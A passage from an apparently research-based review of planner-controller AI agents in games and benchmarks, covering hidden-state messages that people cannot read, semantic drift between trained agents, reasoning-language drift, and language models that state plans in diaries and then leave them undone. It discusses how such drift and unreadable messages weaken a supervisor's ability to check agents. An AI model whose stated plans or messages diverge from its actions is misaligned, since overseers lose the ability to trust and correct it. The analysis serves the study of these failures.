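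With this division, an emergency can change the army's instructions without changing those for the cities. A person can also read what each controller was told, because the instructions are sent as text. Some of the goals are commitments that can be checked, such as producing three settlers and two granaries within ten turns.

But each controller receives only its own instructions and information about its immediate surroundings, so the connections between parts of the plan can get lost. Suppose the plan is for soldiers to clear a site before settlers found a city there. The military controller gets "clear the site" and the civilian controller gets "found a city". If the soldiers are late, the settlers may arrive first, unless their instructions mention the soldiers or the danger is close enough for their controller to detect. The agent would then have broken the plan even though both controllers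 followed their instructions.

Something similar may have happened in one of SAGA's worst games. The military controller garrisoned SAGA's frontier cities, but the city controller never built walls there, and the enemy captured the cities late in the game. However, Jin and colleagues present the game as a case of overcorrection, and the planner may never have ordered any walls. If so, no instruction was lost between the planner and the controllers.

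It is also unclear how much dividing the plan helps. In ten games per method, SAGA averaged 60.7 points and the best of five alternative planners averaged 47.8, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.06). SAGA's clearest advantage was in buildings, where it averaged 16.3 and no alternative averaged more than 7.5. This is consistent with separate plans protecting long-term investments, but SAGA also had better map descriptions, tools for looking up information and a system for setting short-term goals. It averaged only 5.9 buildings without the short-term goals and 3.8 without the tools, so dividing the plan can't explain the advantage by itself. Jin and colleagues did not test a version of SAGA that wrote a single plan and kept everything else.

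### A plan that reaches the controller as numbers

*TaskFrame* (Wang, Pu and colleagues, October 2026), a system for the building and survival game *Minecraft*, has the tightest connection between planner and controller. The planner is a language model that can also read images. Given a screenshot and an instruction such as "collect oak logs across the river", it writes a list of short steps and ends each one with a special marker. While the model processes a marker, it computes a long list of numbers called a *hidden state*, which represents the step in its context. TaskFrame saves each hidden state and gives the controller the one for the current step instead of words.

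The controller is a smaller, goal-conditioned policy network that takes the hidden state as its goal. At every step of the game, it uses this goal and about one second of recent video to choose key presses and mouse movements. People can still inspect the written steps, but the controller never receives them.

A hidden state can carry information that a short sentence leaves out, because it also depends on the screenshot and the earlier steps. This seems to matter in practice, since TaskFrame succeeded in 51% of its attempts to kill animals and zombies, but in only 31% when the planner had no screenshot. Success fell to 13% when the researchers supplied a hidden state for the wrong goal, which shows that the hidden state also influences the controller.

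The advantage over written instructions is smaller. Wang and colleagues compared how well different versions predicted human players' actions in recorded games. For key presses, the version that used hidden states scored 0.27 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and a version that received the planner's steps as text scored 0.24. Even the correct steps, taken from the recordings' annotations, raised the score only to 0.29, which suggests that most of the remaining error lay in the controller. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing text with hidden states, because the text version used a general-purpose model to turn each step into numbers, while TaskFrame's planner and controller were trained together. The researchers credit the improvement to this joint training.

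These results provide little evidence about longer plans. The *Minecraft* tests used single tasks, such as killing a nearby cow or breaking a block, with no rival player. TaskFrame can't detect when it has finished a step, so something outside the agent has to move it on to the next one. It also doesn't replan after a failure, which would be a serious weakness against an opponent trying to make its plans fail.

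TaskFrame's planner sends the controller a hidden state, which a person cannot read as a command. The planner could write "kill the cow" in two different situations and produce two different hidden states, and the words alone would not reveal the difference. The hidden state is related to the words of the step, because the planner computes it while processing them. But the final stage of training rewards only the accuracy of the controller's actions and does not check that the hidden state still matches the meaning of the sentence. If the two stopped matching, the controller could follow its input perfectly and still diverge from the written plan. To detect this, a supervisor would have to change the hidden state and watch what the controller did, whereas in SwarmBrain anyone could find the missing order to train Roaches by comparing two lists.

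## Controllers that cannot follow the plan or were not trained to

A controller can receive a plan intact and still not carry it out, either because it lacks the skill or because its training never rewarded it for following the plan.

### Lack of skill

Suppose a controller is ordered to hold the bridge but has never learned to keep its units in one place, so they chase the first enemy they see. This is a divergence, because the units could have stayed, even though this controller was unlikely to keep them there.

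Better controllers can greatly improve an agent's success rate. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* compared agents that used a general-purpose method to carry out their plans with agents that used an executor built for their chosen type of plan. The specialised executors raised the success rate from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores, and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Neither test has an opponent. Both count completed tasks, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from following the plan more closely.

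More training is the usual cure for a lack of skill. Whether it also makes a controller obedient depends on what the training rewards.

### Why a reward for winning does not require obedience

Consider a controller that learns by trial and error and receives a reward only for winning. In a given situation, let $M$ be the set of moves it could make, and let $M_g$ be the moves in $M$ that fit the planner's goal $g$. Let $W(a)$ be the chance of winning after move $a$ if the controller plays as well as possible from then on. Then

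$$\max_{a \in M_g} W(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in M} W(a)$$

because every move on the left is also available on the right. An obedient controller wins with at most the probability on the left. A controller that ignores the goal and always makes the best move in $M$ wins with the probability on the right, so it does at least as well.

If the planner chooses a good goal, the best move fits it, so a controller that follows the goal earns the same reward as one that just plays the best move. If the planner chooses badly, following the goal wins fewer games, so training discourages it. Suppose that in the bridge game, attacking on turn 4 wins 70% of the time and holding wins 60%. Training on results alone would favour attacking, even if the planner wrote "hold" in every game.

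This argument assumes that the controller can see everything it needs to find the best move. If the planner sees more, its goal contains useful information, and a controller can win more often by using it. But the controller can use the goal without obeying it. Suppose an overcautious planner writes "hold" whenever its scouts find an enemy camp nearby, and most of these camps are poorly defended. A controller that can't see the camps could learn to treat "hold" as a sign that there is a camp worth attacking.

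The inequality also shows only what the reward allows. A controller might still obey because following a sensible goal is easier than working out a strategy from scratch, or because it was already obedient when this training began. Designers can also write a separate reward for each goal, as Electronic Arts did for its four skills, although the reward may not closely match the goal's name.

### The Cyberwheel experiment

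*Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models*, published in October 2026, tested controllers that were not directly rewarded for following the plan. Its agents defended a computer network in Cyberwheel, a simulator from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A scripted attacker starts on a random machine, scans the network, moves to other machines and then tries to disrupt a server. The planner picks one subnet, or section of the network, to defend for the next five steps. At each step, the controller places a decoy, isolates a machine or does nothing.

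The reward deducts between 1 and 50 points for each successful action by the attacker, depending on its severity. It adds 10 to 25 points for results such as catching the attacker or protecting a critical machine, and deducts points for isolating machines, especially healthy ones. It also adjusts the score when the defender acts outside the attacker's subnet. This presumably encourages the controller to pursue the attacker, whichever subnet the planner has chosen.

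The researchers compared three arrangements. In the first, reinforcement learning trained both the planner and the controller, anew for each network size. In the second, a language model replaced the planner but not the trained controller. In the third, the language model did both jobs. They tested six language models, two of them specialised in cybersecurity, on networks of 15, 100 and 1,010 machines. None of the models was trained for the task. Each combination played 20 episodes of 100 steps, and all used the same random seed.

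The compromise rate is the percentage of steps in which the attacker moved to another machine, the impact rate is the percentage in which it disrupted its target, and the defence rate is the percentage in which its action failed or hit a decoy. On the largest network, the trained pair had a compromise rate of 17.95%. Replacing only the planner with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B lowered this to 11.75%, and using Llama for execution as well lowered it to 1.00%. The table gives all three rates on that network, first with each language model as planner only and then with the same model in both roles.

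| Language model | Compromise (%): planner only / both jobs | Impact (%): planner only / both jobs | Defence (%): planner only / both jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.75 / 4.60 | 9.25 / 2.95 | 25.00 / 65.90 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.75 / 1.15 | 9.25 / 0.10 | 25.00 / 83.10 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.75 / 1.00 | 9.25 / 0.00 | 25.00 / 87.95 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | 10.75 / 1.85 | 8.40 / 0.85 | 32.30 / 82.30 |
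| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.15 / 17.00 | 9.10 / 14.10 | 28.40 / 2.20 |
| Trendyol-Cybersecurity-70B | 13.05 / 14.45 | 10.85 / 11.60 | 20.05 / 12.95 |

Three planners, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, had exactly the same results with the trained controller. Each planner's rates correspond to 235 compromises, 185 impacts and 500 successful defences over 2,000 steps, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The controller may have ignored the planner's goal, or the three planners may have chosen the same subnets. Either explanation would produce identical games, because the controller always took its highest-rated action and the seed was the same. The researchers did not analyse the records of individual decisions, which could have shown which explanation was correct.

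The other results make it unlikely that the controller's play was completely independent of the goal. The remaining three planners had different rates with the same controller and seed, and only their choice of subnets could have caused this. On the smallest network, the impact rate ranged from 0.25% with Foundation-Sec-8B to 16.45% with Llama-3.3-70B. However, these differences don't prove that the controller followed the goal. Decoys go into the selected subnet, so if the software enforces this, the planner's choice could change the game even if the controller ignored it.

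Llama's 16.45% is surprising, because the trained planner got 1.22% on that network and Llama got 0.10% when it was both planner and controller. The trained controller may have adapted to its own planner's plans and responded badly to those of a different planner.

All three rates measure how the attack went, not whether the controller did what the planner asked, so the drop from 11.75% to 1.00% could come from better tactics, closer adherence to the plan, or both. The researchers also did not test a trained planner with a language-model controller, which would have helped separate the value of good planning from that of good execution.

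### Learning from people who follow orders

One way to train a more obedient controller is to have it imitate people who are following orders. Hu, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions*, did this with MiniRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and attack each other's bases. They paired people to play against scripted opponents. One person wrote instructions but could not control units, while the other controlled the units and had the task of carrying out the instructions rather than winning. Newcomers had to show that they could follow simple orders before their games counted, and the instruction-writer could warn a partner who did not follow instructions.

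The resulting 5,392 games contain about 76,000 instructions, such as "Send all but 1 peasant to mine". Hu and colleagues trained a planner to imitate the people giving instructions and, separately, a controller to imitate the people following them. Their best planner chose from the 500 most common instructions, and the controller used the latest five. Against a controller that imitated the same moves without instructions, this pair won 57.9% of games and lost 30.5%.

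In principle, imitation avoids the problem in the inequality above. If a person in the training data read "build 3 dragons" and built three, the controller has to build three to match, even if archers would have won. Hu and colleagues report that the controller often got such numbers right but sometimes acted without instructions. They attribute this partly to people in the data who did the same and partly to the controller's failure to learn how actions depended on instructions. The planner also ordered attacks with units it didn't have, which no controller could have carried out.

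Imitation still leaves room for ignoring orders when the situation gives them away. If people almost always order archers when dragons appear, a controller can learn to build archers at the sight of a dragon and never read the order. *APT* (2026), a study of robot controllers, puts a limit on how much this costs in training. Let $L$ be the lowest training error that a controller can achieve when imitating human actions, and let $\varepsilon$ be an upper limit on the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the controller has seen the scene. Then

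$$L_{\text{with instruction}} \;\le\; L_{\text{without instruction}} \;\le\; L_{\text{with instruction}} + \varepsilon$$

If every scene comes with only one possible instruction, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the controller performs just as well when it ignores the instruction. In MiniRTS, leaving out the instructions raised the error from 2.88 to 3.15, so the controller had only a modest incentive to use them.

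*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a controller can complete many tasks without following instructions. A robot controller trained without ever seeing the instructions still completed 44.6% of tasks in a simulated kitchen, compared with 47.8% for a controller that received them. In another set of tasks, the same arrangement of objects could call for different actions, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove. There, the controller without instructions succeeded 9.8% of the time, and the one with them 97.4%. A game-playing controller might similarly appear to follow the planner's instructions until they called for something unusual.

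Some robot controllers respond to an instruction but carry it out incorrectly. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) found that when researchers moved an object, a controller called π0.5 attended to the right object but reached for where it had been during training. Changing the instruction would still change what π0.5 did, so a test that only checks whether the instruction has an effect would miss this problem.

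### Semantic drift

Hu and colleagues suggested reinforcement learning as the next step, and Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) tried it in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*. They started with the imitation-trained pair and trained the planner and controller together on wins and losses. This can cause *semantic drift*, in which the pair comes to use words in ways that don't fit their ordinary meanings. The planner might write "build swordsmen" in situations that call for spearmen, and the controller might build spearmen. The two still work together well, but their play differs from the strategy a person would read in the instructions.

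Jacob and colleagues explain the cause with a tiny game. The planner sees a triangle or a square, with equal probability, and sends the message "push red" or "push blue". The controller sees only the message and pushes a button. The pair wins if the button is red for a triangle or blue for a square. Let $p$ be the chance that the planner names the right button, and $c$ the chance that the controller pushes the button named. They win if both do this or if neither does, so their chance of winning is

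$$W = pc + (1-p)(1-c)$$

If $p$ and $c$ are both 1, the pair always wins and the words have their ordinary meanings. If both are 0, the pair also always wins, but "push red" means "push the blue button". Both cases earn the same reward for winning.

The starting point decides which one the pair reaches. Training changes each probability in the direction that raises $W$, at a rate given by its slope:

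$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2c - 1, \qquad \frac{dc}{dt} = 2p - 1$$

Adding these shows that $p + c$ changes at the rate $2(p + c - 1)$, so a total that starts below 1 keeps falling. Subtracting them shows that the gap between $p$ and $c$ shrinks. Both probabilities therefore end up at 0. For example, suppose the controller interprets the messages correctly 60% of the time ($c = 0.6$), but the planner names the right button only 30% of the time ($p = 0.3$). The planner improves at first, to about 33%. But because its messages are still usually wrong, the controller wins more often by doing the opposite of what they say, so $c$ falls. Once $c$ is below one half, the planner wins more often by naming the wrong button, so $p$ falls too. The pair ends up winning every game with the meanings of the two messages swapped.

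The proposed remedy is to have one controller serve several planners, each playing a different version of the game. In the second version of the tiny game, a triangle calls for blue and a square for red. If the two planners start identical, any misreading that helps the controller in one version hurts it equally in the other, so at first it has no incentive to change. As long as the controller usually takes the words literally, each planner does better by using them literally, which makes the literal reading more rewarding for the controller. Jacob and colleagues prove that drift never happens under these conditions if $c$ starts above one half. Their proof covers only this game, with agents that each have a single adjustable probability.

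They then tested the remedy in versions of MiniRTS that changed which units were strong against which. The planner could still choose only from 500 instructions written by people, so its orders stayed in readable English even if their meanings changed, and a reader could not have detected such a change from the wording. The table shows how often the trained controllers beat scripted opponents in the original version, first with the planner they were trained with and then with the planner from before reinforcement learning.

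| Controller's reinforcement learning | Wins with its own planner | Wins with the earlier planner |
|---|---|---|
| One version, 15,000 games | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| One version, 45,000 games | 86.9% | 59.2% |
| Three versions, 15,000 games each | 76.5% | 60.7% |

Reinforcement learning helped a great deal, since the pair won 30.3% of its games before this training. The last two rows are the fairest comparison, because both controllers played 45,000 games in total. The controller trained on one version won more often with its own planner, but its win rate fell by nearly 28 points with the earlier planner, compared with about 16 points for the controller trained on three versions. This fits the idea that the controller trained on one version relied more on private meanings. Part of each drop probably has a simpler cause, since the earlier planner had never been trained to win and may have given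 worse orders.

Instructions still affected how the controllers played. When the controller trained on three versions of the game played a version that was new to it, it won 88.3% of games with a planner trained for that version, but only 33.2% with a planner that gave random orders.

Jacob and colleagues also tested the controllers more directly by giving them random orders to train particular units. For each type of unit, they measured how often the controller trained a different one, then added up these proportions. The total was 2.98 for the controller trained on one version and 1.98 for the one trained on three, so the remedy reduced the mismatch but did not eliminate it. They did not report a total for the controller before reinforcement learning, so it is hard to say how much of either total comes from drift and how much from mistakes the controller was already making. Some of the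 random orders may also have been for units that the controller couldn't train at the time.

Some words changed meaning more than others. When ordered to produce swordsmen, the controller increasingly produced spearmen, and Jacob and colleagues suggest this happened because spearmen are slightly stronger overall. A controller that misread the order would then win more games, and training would reinforce the misreading.

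### Language models trained in pairs

More recent work trains two copies of a language model together as planner and controller, mostly on mathematics problems, where there is no opponent. In *ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025), the planner describes how to approach a problem and the controller works out the answer. *ReMA* acknowledges that if both learn at once, the controller "might disregard the high-level policy entirely", for example by solving the problem correctly despite bad instructions. Wan and colleagues also penalised the planner for writing an answer itself, so that it would leave this to the controller.

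A planner can also stop making plans. In an experiment by Wan and colleagues, the planner could break the problem into parts, rewrite it or pass it on without a plan. A model of about one billion parameters soon settled on the last option, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of producing the required format. A model eight times larger learned to vary its approach with the difficulty of the problem.

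When the two agents exchange several messages, the controller can stop contributing. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, measured each agent's influence by hiding one of its messages from the model and checking how much the probabilities for the next message changed. During ReMA's training, the controller's influence fell almost to zero while the planner's grew. The controller often wrote nothing or repeated what the planner had written. The planner was doing most of the controller's work, which is almost the reverse of the controller ignoring the plan.

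Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training formula, which divides the credit for a conversation by its number of turns. If two conversations earn the same reward, each turn counts for half in a two-turn conversation but only a quarter in a four-turn one. Training therefore favours short conversations, which a controller that contributes little tends to produce. They remove this division, reward messages that influence what follows, and train the controller to discard its earlier work when that helps. With a seven-billion-parameter model, these changes raised the pair's average score on seven mathematics tests from 52.0% to 58.4%. A single model trained alone scored 55.1%, higher than the pair without the changes.

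Neither study measured whether words changed their meaning. Sullivan and Koller (2026) come closer in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, but they studied single models that write out their reasoning before an answer. They prove that when only the answer earns a reward, there is no limit to how far the model's language can move from human language. Much as in the tiny signalling game, this is because any wording that leads to the right answer earns the same reward. Training on example texts does impose a limit.

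Sullivan and Koller tested this on school mathematics with three small models. Other language models tried to guess each answer from part of the written reasoning, without seeing the question. For a Llama and a Gemma model, the reasoning was harder to follow after answer-only training than after training on examples. For a Qwen model there was almost no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, so they conclude that drift mainly arises when a model has to learn something new. Separately trained copies of Llama and Gemma also had more trouble following each other's reasoning after answer-only training, which suggests that each copy had drifted in its own direction. If the same happens to planners and controllers, replacing one member of a trained pair could cause misunderstandings even if both started from the same model.

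Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift limits the reward a model can earn. The theorem doesn't show that high rewards require unreadable reasoning, because their measure of drift includes the answers as well as the reasoning. A model that gave unusually accurate answers in plain English would also count as having drifted.

Checking the meaning of messages separately from the outcome can catch some drift. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) has agents apply the same terms to shared examples, limits them to terms they largely agree on, and repeats the test later in case meanings have changed. The method cut disagreement by 51% with fine-tuned language models.

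Another approach is to reward each agent for its own job. *MarsRL* (2025) points out that a shared reward still credits a checker that wrongly reports an error in a correct solution, as long as the final answer is right. It therefore scores each agent's work separately against a reference answer. A game designer could similarly reward a controller for keeping the planner's commitments, such as staying at the bridge until turn 10. This would also train the controller to carry out bad orders, so it would lose some games that a less obedient controller could have won.

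## Plans that a model states and then leaves undone

A language model can leave its own plan undone even when it makes every move itself, without a separate controller. When a planned step goes undone, the model has either taken other actions or tried the step and failed. The most detailed figures on how often this happens come from a single strategy game and several tests without an opponent.

### Diary entries in *Civilization VI*

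*CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) had language models play full games of *Civilization VI* against its built-in computer players. A game can last more than 300 turns. The model plays through 76 tools, which look up information or give orders, such as moving a unit or choosing what a city builds. It sees only the text these tools return, not a map.

All the models received the same playbook, a long set of instructions and advice. It required them to fill in a diary every turn under five headings. Under "planning", they had to list concrete actions for the next 5 to 10 turns. In a sample entry, the model plans to finish off a barbarian unit and send a settler east on turn 88, then found a city on turn 89. Anyone with a log of the game can check whether a model carried out a plan this specific.

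To score such entries, Andrews and colleagues had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, pick out the commitments and label each one as executed, partly executed or not executed within the next $K$ turns. If $Y$ is the number executed, $P$ the number partly executed and $N$ the number of all commitments, the score is

$$\text{RAG@}K = \frac{Y + 0.5P}{N}$$

RAG stands for "Reflection–Action Gap", but a higher score means better follow-through. For example, a model that carries out two of its four commitments, half-finishes a third and neglects the fourth scores 2.5 out of 4, or 62.5%.

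| Turns allowed | All three pooled | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40.8% | 50.0% | 44.1% | 33.6% |
| 10 | 57.7% | 65.8% | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| 20 | 63.4% | 68.4% | 66.9% | 57.3% |

The low scores at five turns are not concerning, since the plans covered up to ten. The small rise after ten turns is more worrying. Doubling the window to twenty turns added less than six points, and it should have added many more if the models had mostly been running late. Within twenty turns, the models carried out about 54% of their commitments in full and 18% in part, and did not carry out the other 27.5% at all.

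A whole diary entry is less likely to be carried out than these figures suggest, because each entry contained about five commitments. If each commitment independently had a 54% chance of being fully carried out within twenty turns, about 5% of five-commitment plans would be completed in that time.

The scores cover only 142 commitments, from 27 diary entries in 13 of the 23 games Andrews and colleagues ran that met their standards. Each game cost $31 to $229 in fees. The researchers chose entries from early, middle and late play, not at random. They had meant to use 35, but one contained no plan and Haiku's output for seven others was unusable. The percentages in the table are consistent with totals of 68 commitments for GPT-5.4, 55 for Claude and just 19 for Gemini, so Gemini's lead means very little.

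Haiku's labels seem fairly reliable. One of the researchers independently labelled 100 commitments and agreed with Haiku on 92 of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two judges always agree, was 0.87. Haiku and Claude Opus come from the same company, which could have biased the labels, but Claude Opus had the lowest score of the three.

The models played these games in April 2026, and newer ones may follow through better. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), more recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, wrote a blueprint for a video game and then built it, which took about 1,000 model calls on average. According to the development logs, the agents rarely lost track of the goal. However, they had no opponent to disrupt their plans, and keeping track of a goal is easier than carrying out every item on a list.

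### Undone items that are not divergences

RAG@K lowers a model's score whether the model neglects its plan or changes it for a good reason. Suppose a model plans to found a city by turn 89, but sees an enemy army on turn 87 and keeps its settler at home. Its score falls even though it replanned sensibly. The score also falls if the enemy captures the settler, which makes the commitment impossible. Neither case is a divergence, so the true rate of divergence is probably lower than the rate inferred from the scores. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but do not estimate how many undone commitments it affects.

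The diary makes it hard to tell, even from the game's log, whether the model withdrew a commitment or forgot it. The model writes a new entry every turn, so it has written about ten newer plans by the time a ten-turn window closes. If those plans don't mention the city, either could have happened. RAG@K doesn't account for the later entries.

An undone plan is stronger evidence of neglect when no opponent could have blocked it. Andrews and colleagues give "Build campuses in new cities", "Found second city" and "Check victory progress" as examples of undone items. An opponent can prevent a new city by occupying its site or destroying the units on their way to it, but can't stop the model from checking how close each player is to winning, which takes one call. A model that plans this check and then goes ten turns without making it has most likely neglected its plan.

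The playbook may have lowered the scores. It requires a plan every turn, and a model may list actions just to fill in the heading. The score therefore measures how well models carry out plans they are required to write, which may differ from the plans they would form unprompted. The diary was also meant to help with memory in long games, and the model can retrieve old entries with one of its tools. Andrews and colleagues did not test whether keeping the diary made the models more or less likely to carry out their plans.

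Finally, some commitments may have gone undone because commands failed. The researchers recorded how often each tool failed, but not how many undone commitments these failures explain.

### Rare checks on rivals

The playbook advised the models to check every player's progress towards victory every 20 turns. They did so only once every 30 to 75 turns, or about 4 to 10 times per game. Excluding routine calls such as ending a turn, 1% to 2% of their calls were checks on the wider strategic situation.

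The models lost 20 of the 23 games. In every loss, a check at least 20 turns before the end would have revealed that a rival was threatening to win. In 8 of these losses, the model made no such check during the last 20 turns. More checking might not have prevented these losses, since a model can learn of a threat and still be unable to stop it.

Wilkinson describes two games of this kind in *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026). In one, the agent was close to a diplomatic victory and didn't notice that French culture had been spreading through every city on the map for a hundred turns. By then it had no peaceful way to stop France, so it destroyed the city of Toulouse with nuclear weapons, but France still won. In the other, the agent built up its science while France spread Catholicism for 76 turns, although the agent had tools for tracking religion and standing instructions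 to use them.

A skipped check counts as a divergence from the model's stated strategy only if the model had put that check in its own plan. Ignoring the playbook's advice to check doesn't count, because the researchers wrote the playbook. But rare checks matter even when a model follows its plan perfectly. An agent pursuing a diplomatic victory can carry out everything it planned in its diary while a rival is about to win by other means, and someone reading the diary would see no sign of the threat.

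They also make sensible replanning a less convincing explanation in some cases. A model that hasn't looked at its rivals' progress can't have dropped a commitment in response to it. The models checked for nearby threats much more often, so they could have changed their plans in response to those.

### Matching steps to actions

CivBench scores one commitment at a time. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* instead tests whether a whole plan survives, with its steps in order. Its agents used websites, fixed software bugs and did simulated household chores, so they had no opponents. The researchers ran three language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, under three conditions:

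- **No plan.** The model takes one action at a time and looks at the result before choosing the next, a loop known as ReAct.
- **Plan as text.** The model chooses a type of plan and writes one. It then works in the same loop with the plan in front of it, but nothing forces it to follow the plan.
- **Enforced plan.** The model chooses a type of plan, and a program then runs the task in the way that type requires.

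The same model plans and acts in all of these, so even the enforced version has no separately trained controller. There are four types of plan. A predefined plan is a fixed list of steps, and a sequential plan is a list the model may revise as it goes. A hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals, and a search plan consists of several alternatives.

When the plan is only text, a rule-based program measures fidelity. It removes anything in the plan that isn't an action and tries to match each remaining step to something the agent did. The agent passes only if every step has a match and the matches come in the planned order, but it can take extra actions between steps. In one household task, the model planned to take a mug from the countertop, clean it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine. It had to visit a second countertop to find the mug, which the check allows. It would have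 failed if it had carried out every step except the cleaning.

According to the paper's abstract, agents preserved their plans in 22% to 45% of runs on three of the four tests. The full results range more widely, from 12.1% for Gemma on SWE-bench to 67.9% for DeepSeek on WebArena, a set of website tasks. The table below shows the percentage of plans preserved. Each range covers the three models, and the last row is a calculation for comparison.

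| Test | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 21.5–27.4 | 36.5–49.6 | 4.8–21.4 | 0.0–1.2 | 0.0 |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 28.2–44.6 | 24.8–39.2 | 13.4–31.2 | 8.6–12.7 | 4.2–11.3 |
| SWE-bench (software bugs) | 12.1–25.4 | 13.3–25.6 | 4.1–15.5 | 5.6–21.2 | 0.0–3.6 |
| WebArena (websites) | 42.2–67.9 | 59.1–68.7 | 39.7–64.1 | 18.4–52.3 | 5.4–32.5 |
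| If each step had an 85% chance | | 44–52 | 32–38 | 20–27 | 17 or less |

### Why long plans rarely survive

Some decline with length is unavoidable when a single missed step counts as failure. If an agent follows each step with probability $p$, independently of the others, then a plan of $n$ steps survives with probability $p^n$. For $p = 0.85$,

$$0.85^6 \approx 0.38, \qquad 0.85^{10} \approx 0.20$$

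An agent that follows 85% of its steps would deviate at least once from about four out of five of its ten-step plans. Someone who saw only that result might conclude that the agent mostly ignores its plans.

DeepSeek's results on WebArena fit the formula well. It preserved 68.7% of its plans with four or five steps, which corresponds to following each step about 92% of the time. At that rate, it should preserve about 58% of plans with six or seven steps and 47% of those with eight to ten. The actual figures were 64.1% and 45.0%.

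On ALFWorld, long plans were preserved much less often than a constant per-step rate would predict. Gemma preserved 49.6% of its plans with four or five steps, or about 86% per step. At that rate, it would have preserved 36% of plans in the next length group and 25% in the one after, but it preserved 4.8% and none. One likely reason is that the longer plans were of a different type. Gemma preserved 49% of its sequential plans, which averaged about four steps, and 0.8% of its hierarchical plans, which averaged ten. Longer plans may also go with harder tasks.

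An agent that carries out one step of a plan may also be more likely to carry out the others, which would weaken the effect of length. If an agent followed half of its plans exactly and ignored the other half, its survival rate would be 50% at any plan length. Gemma's results on Mind2Web look slightly like this, because its survival rate levels off at 11% to 13% for plans of more than five steps.

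The checking program's mistakes also add up as plans get longer. If it failed to recognise 5% of the steps that an agent had carried out, it would reject about 40% of perfectly executed ten-step plans, since $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. It is unclear how often it makes this mistake. Two people who judged 100 ALFWorld runs agreed on only 71% of them, with a kappa of 0.35, and the program's kappas with them were 0.31 and 0.34. The program therefore did about as well as a second person would, but the exact percentages aren't very reliable when people disagree this often. Judging whether a model carried out one commitment, as in CivBench, seems much easier than judging whether it carried out a whole plan.

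This check also works poorly for plans that are meant to change. By definition, a model may revise a sequential plan as it learns more, and DeepSeek chose this type for at least 107 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks in each run. The program still compared DeepSeek's actions with the original list, so some of the failures could be legitimate replanning. The problem is worse for search plans. One listed two places to look for a tomato, the fridge and the countertop. An agent that finds the tomato in the fridge has no reason to search the countertop, but would fail the check for skipping it.

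Liu and colleagues found that programming agents without a plan followed a habitual strategy of their own, which overlapped to varying degrees with the standard plan that the researchers gave other agents. Some agents whose actions match their plans may therefore be taking steps they would have taken anyway.

### Programs that enforce the plan

DeepSeek's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 48% to 92% with a specialised executor, a program that enforces the plan. The results for each type of plan suggest that sticking to its plans does not fully explain the model's improvement.

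| How DeepSeek worked on ALFWorld | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No plan | 44.0% |
| Plan as text | 48.0% |
| Predefined plan, enforced | 55.6% |
| Sequential plan, enforced | 63.3% |
| Hierarchical plan, enforced | 84.0% |
| Search plan, enforced | 91.8% |
| The model's own choice of type, enforced | 72.1% |

The predefined plan is the strictest, because the program doesn't let the model change the list. It was also the least successful of the enforced plans, scoring less than eight points higher than a plan given to the model as text. The larger gains came from programs that let the model revise its plan, divided the work into subgoals, or tried several approaches.

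The 92% came from a search in which the model wrote about three alternative plans per task and carried out each one from a fresh start. A judge that couldn't see whether the task had succeeded then picked the most promising attempt. Repetition alone doesn't explain the result, since three attempts without a plan, followed by the same judge, succeeded only 52.6% of the time. An agent in a live match can't use this method because it can't restart the match after seeing how its opponent responds. The 84% for hierarchical plans is more relevant to games, although that method also used more model calls than the loop with a plan as text.

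When a program enforced its hierarchical plans, DeepSeek completed 84% of the household tasks but carried out every step of its plan in only 37%, so in at least 47% of the tasks it reached the goal with part of the plan undone. Many of the missing steps were presumably unnecessary. Enforcing a plan's structure also doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish the plan, because the agent can run out of its 24 permitted actions.

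A plan that looked good did not predict success either. A language-model judge gave DeepSeek's text plans an average of 2.84 out of 3, but the agent completed fewer than half of the tasks with them. The correlation between a plan's rating and success on the task was below 0.2 for every type of plan.

The models also showed little skill at choosing a type of plan. When DeepSeek chose the type for each task, it completed 72.1% of the tasks. Shuffling those choices among the tasks would have given about 74.5%, so they were no better than a general preference for certain types. In a game, this would be a fault in the strategy itself, and a controller that followed the strategy more closely would not correct it.

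### How far ahead to plan

A model is at fault for abandoning a plan only if the plan was still worth following, and plans based on guesses often aren't. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, studied how far ahead a model should plan when it can see only part of its surroundings. They use "commitment" to mean how much a plan relies on unconfirmed assumptions, rather than a single thing the model has promised.

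In Huang and colleagues' main test, the agent has to fetch a coin in a building with nine rooms. It knows which room contains the coin but not how the rooms connect. An *aggressive* planner guesses the unknown connections, writes a complete route and replans when the game rejects a move. A *conservative* planner uses only connections it has seen, so it might plan to enter one unexplored room, look around and then extend the plan. The researchers also gave some aggressive planners statistics about the buildings, such as that room 2 is directly east of room 1 in 86% of them. A hybrid planner with the same statistics starts aggressive and turns conservative after a certain number of failures.

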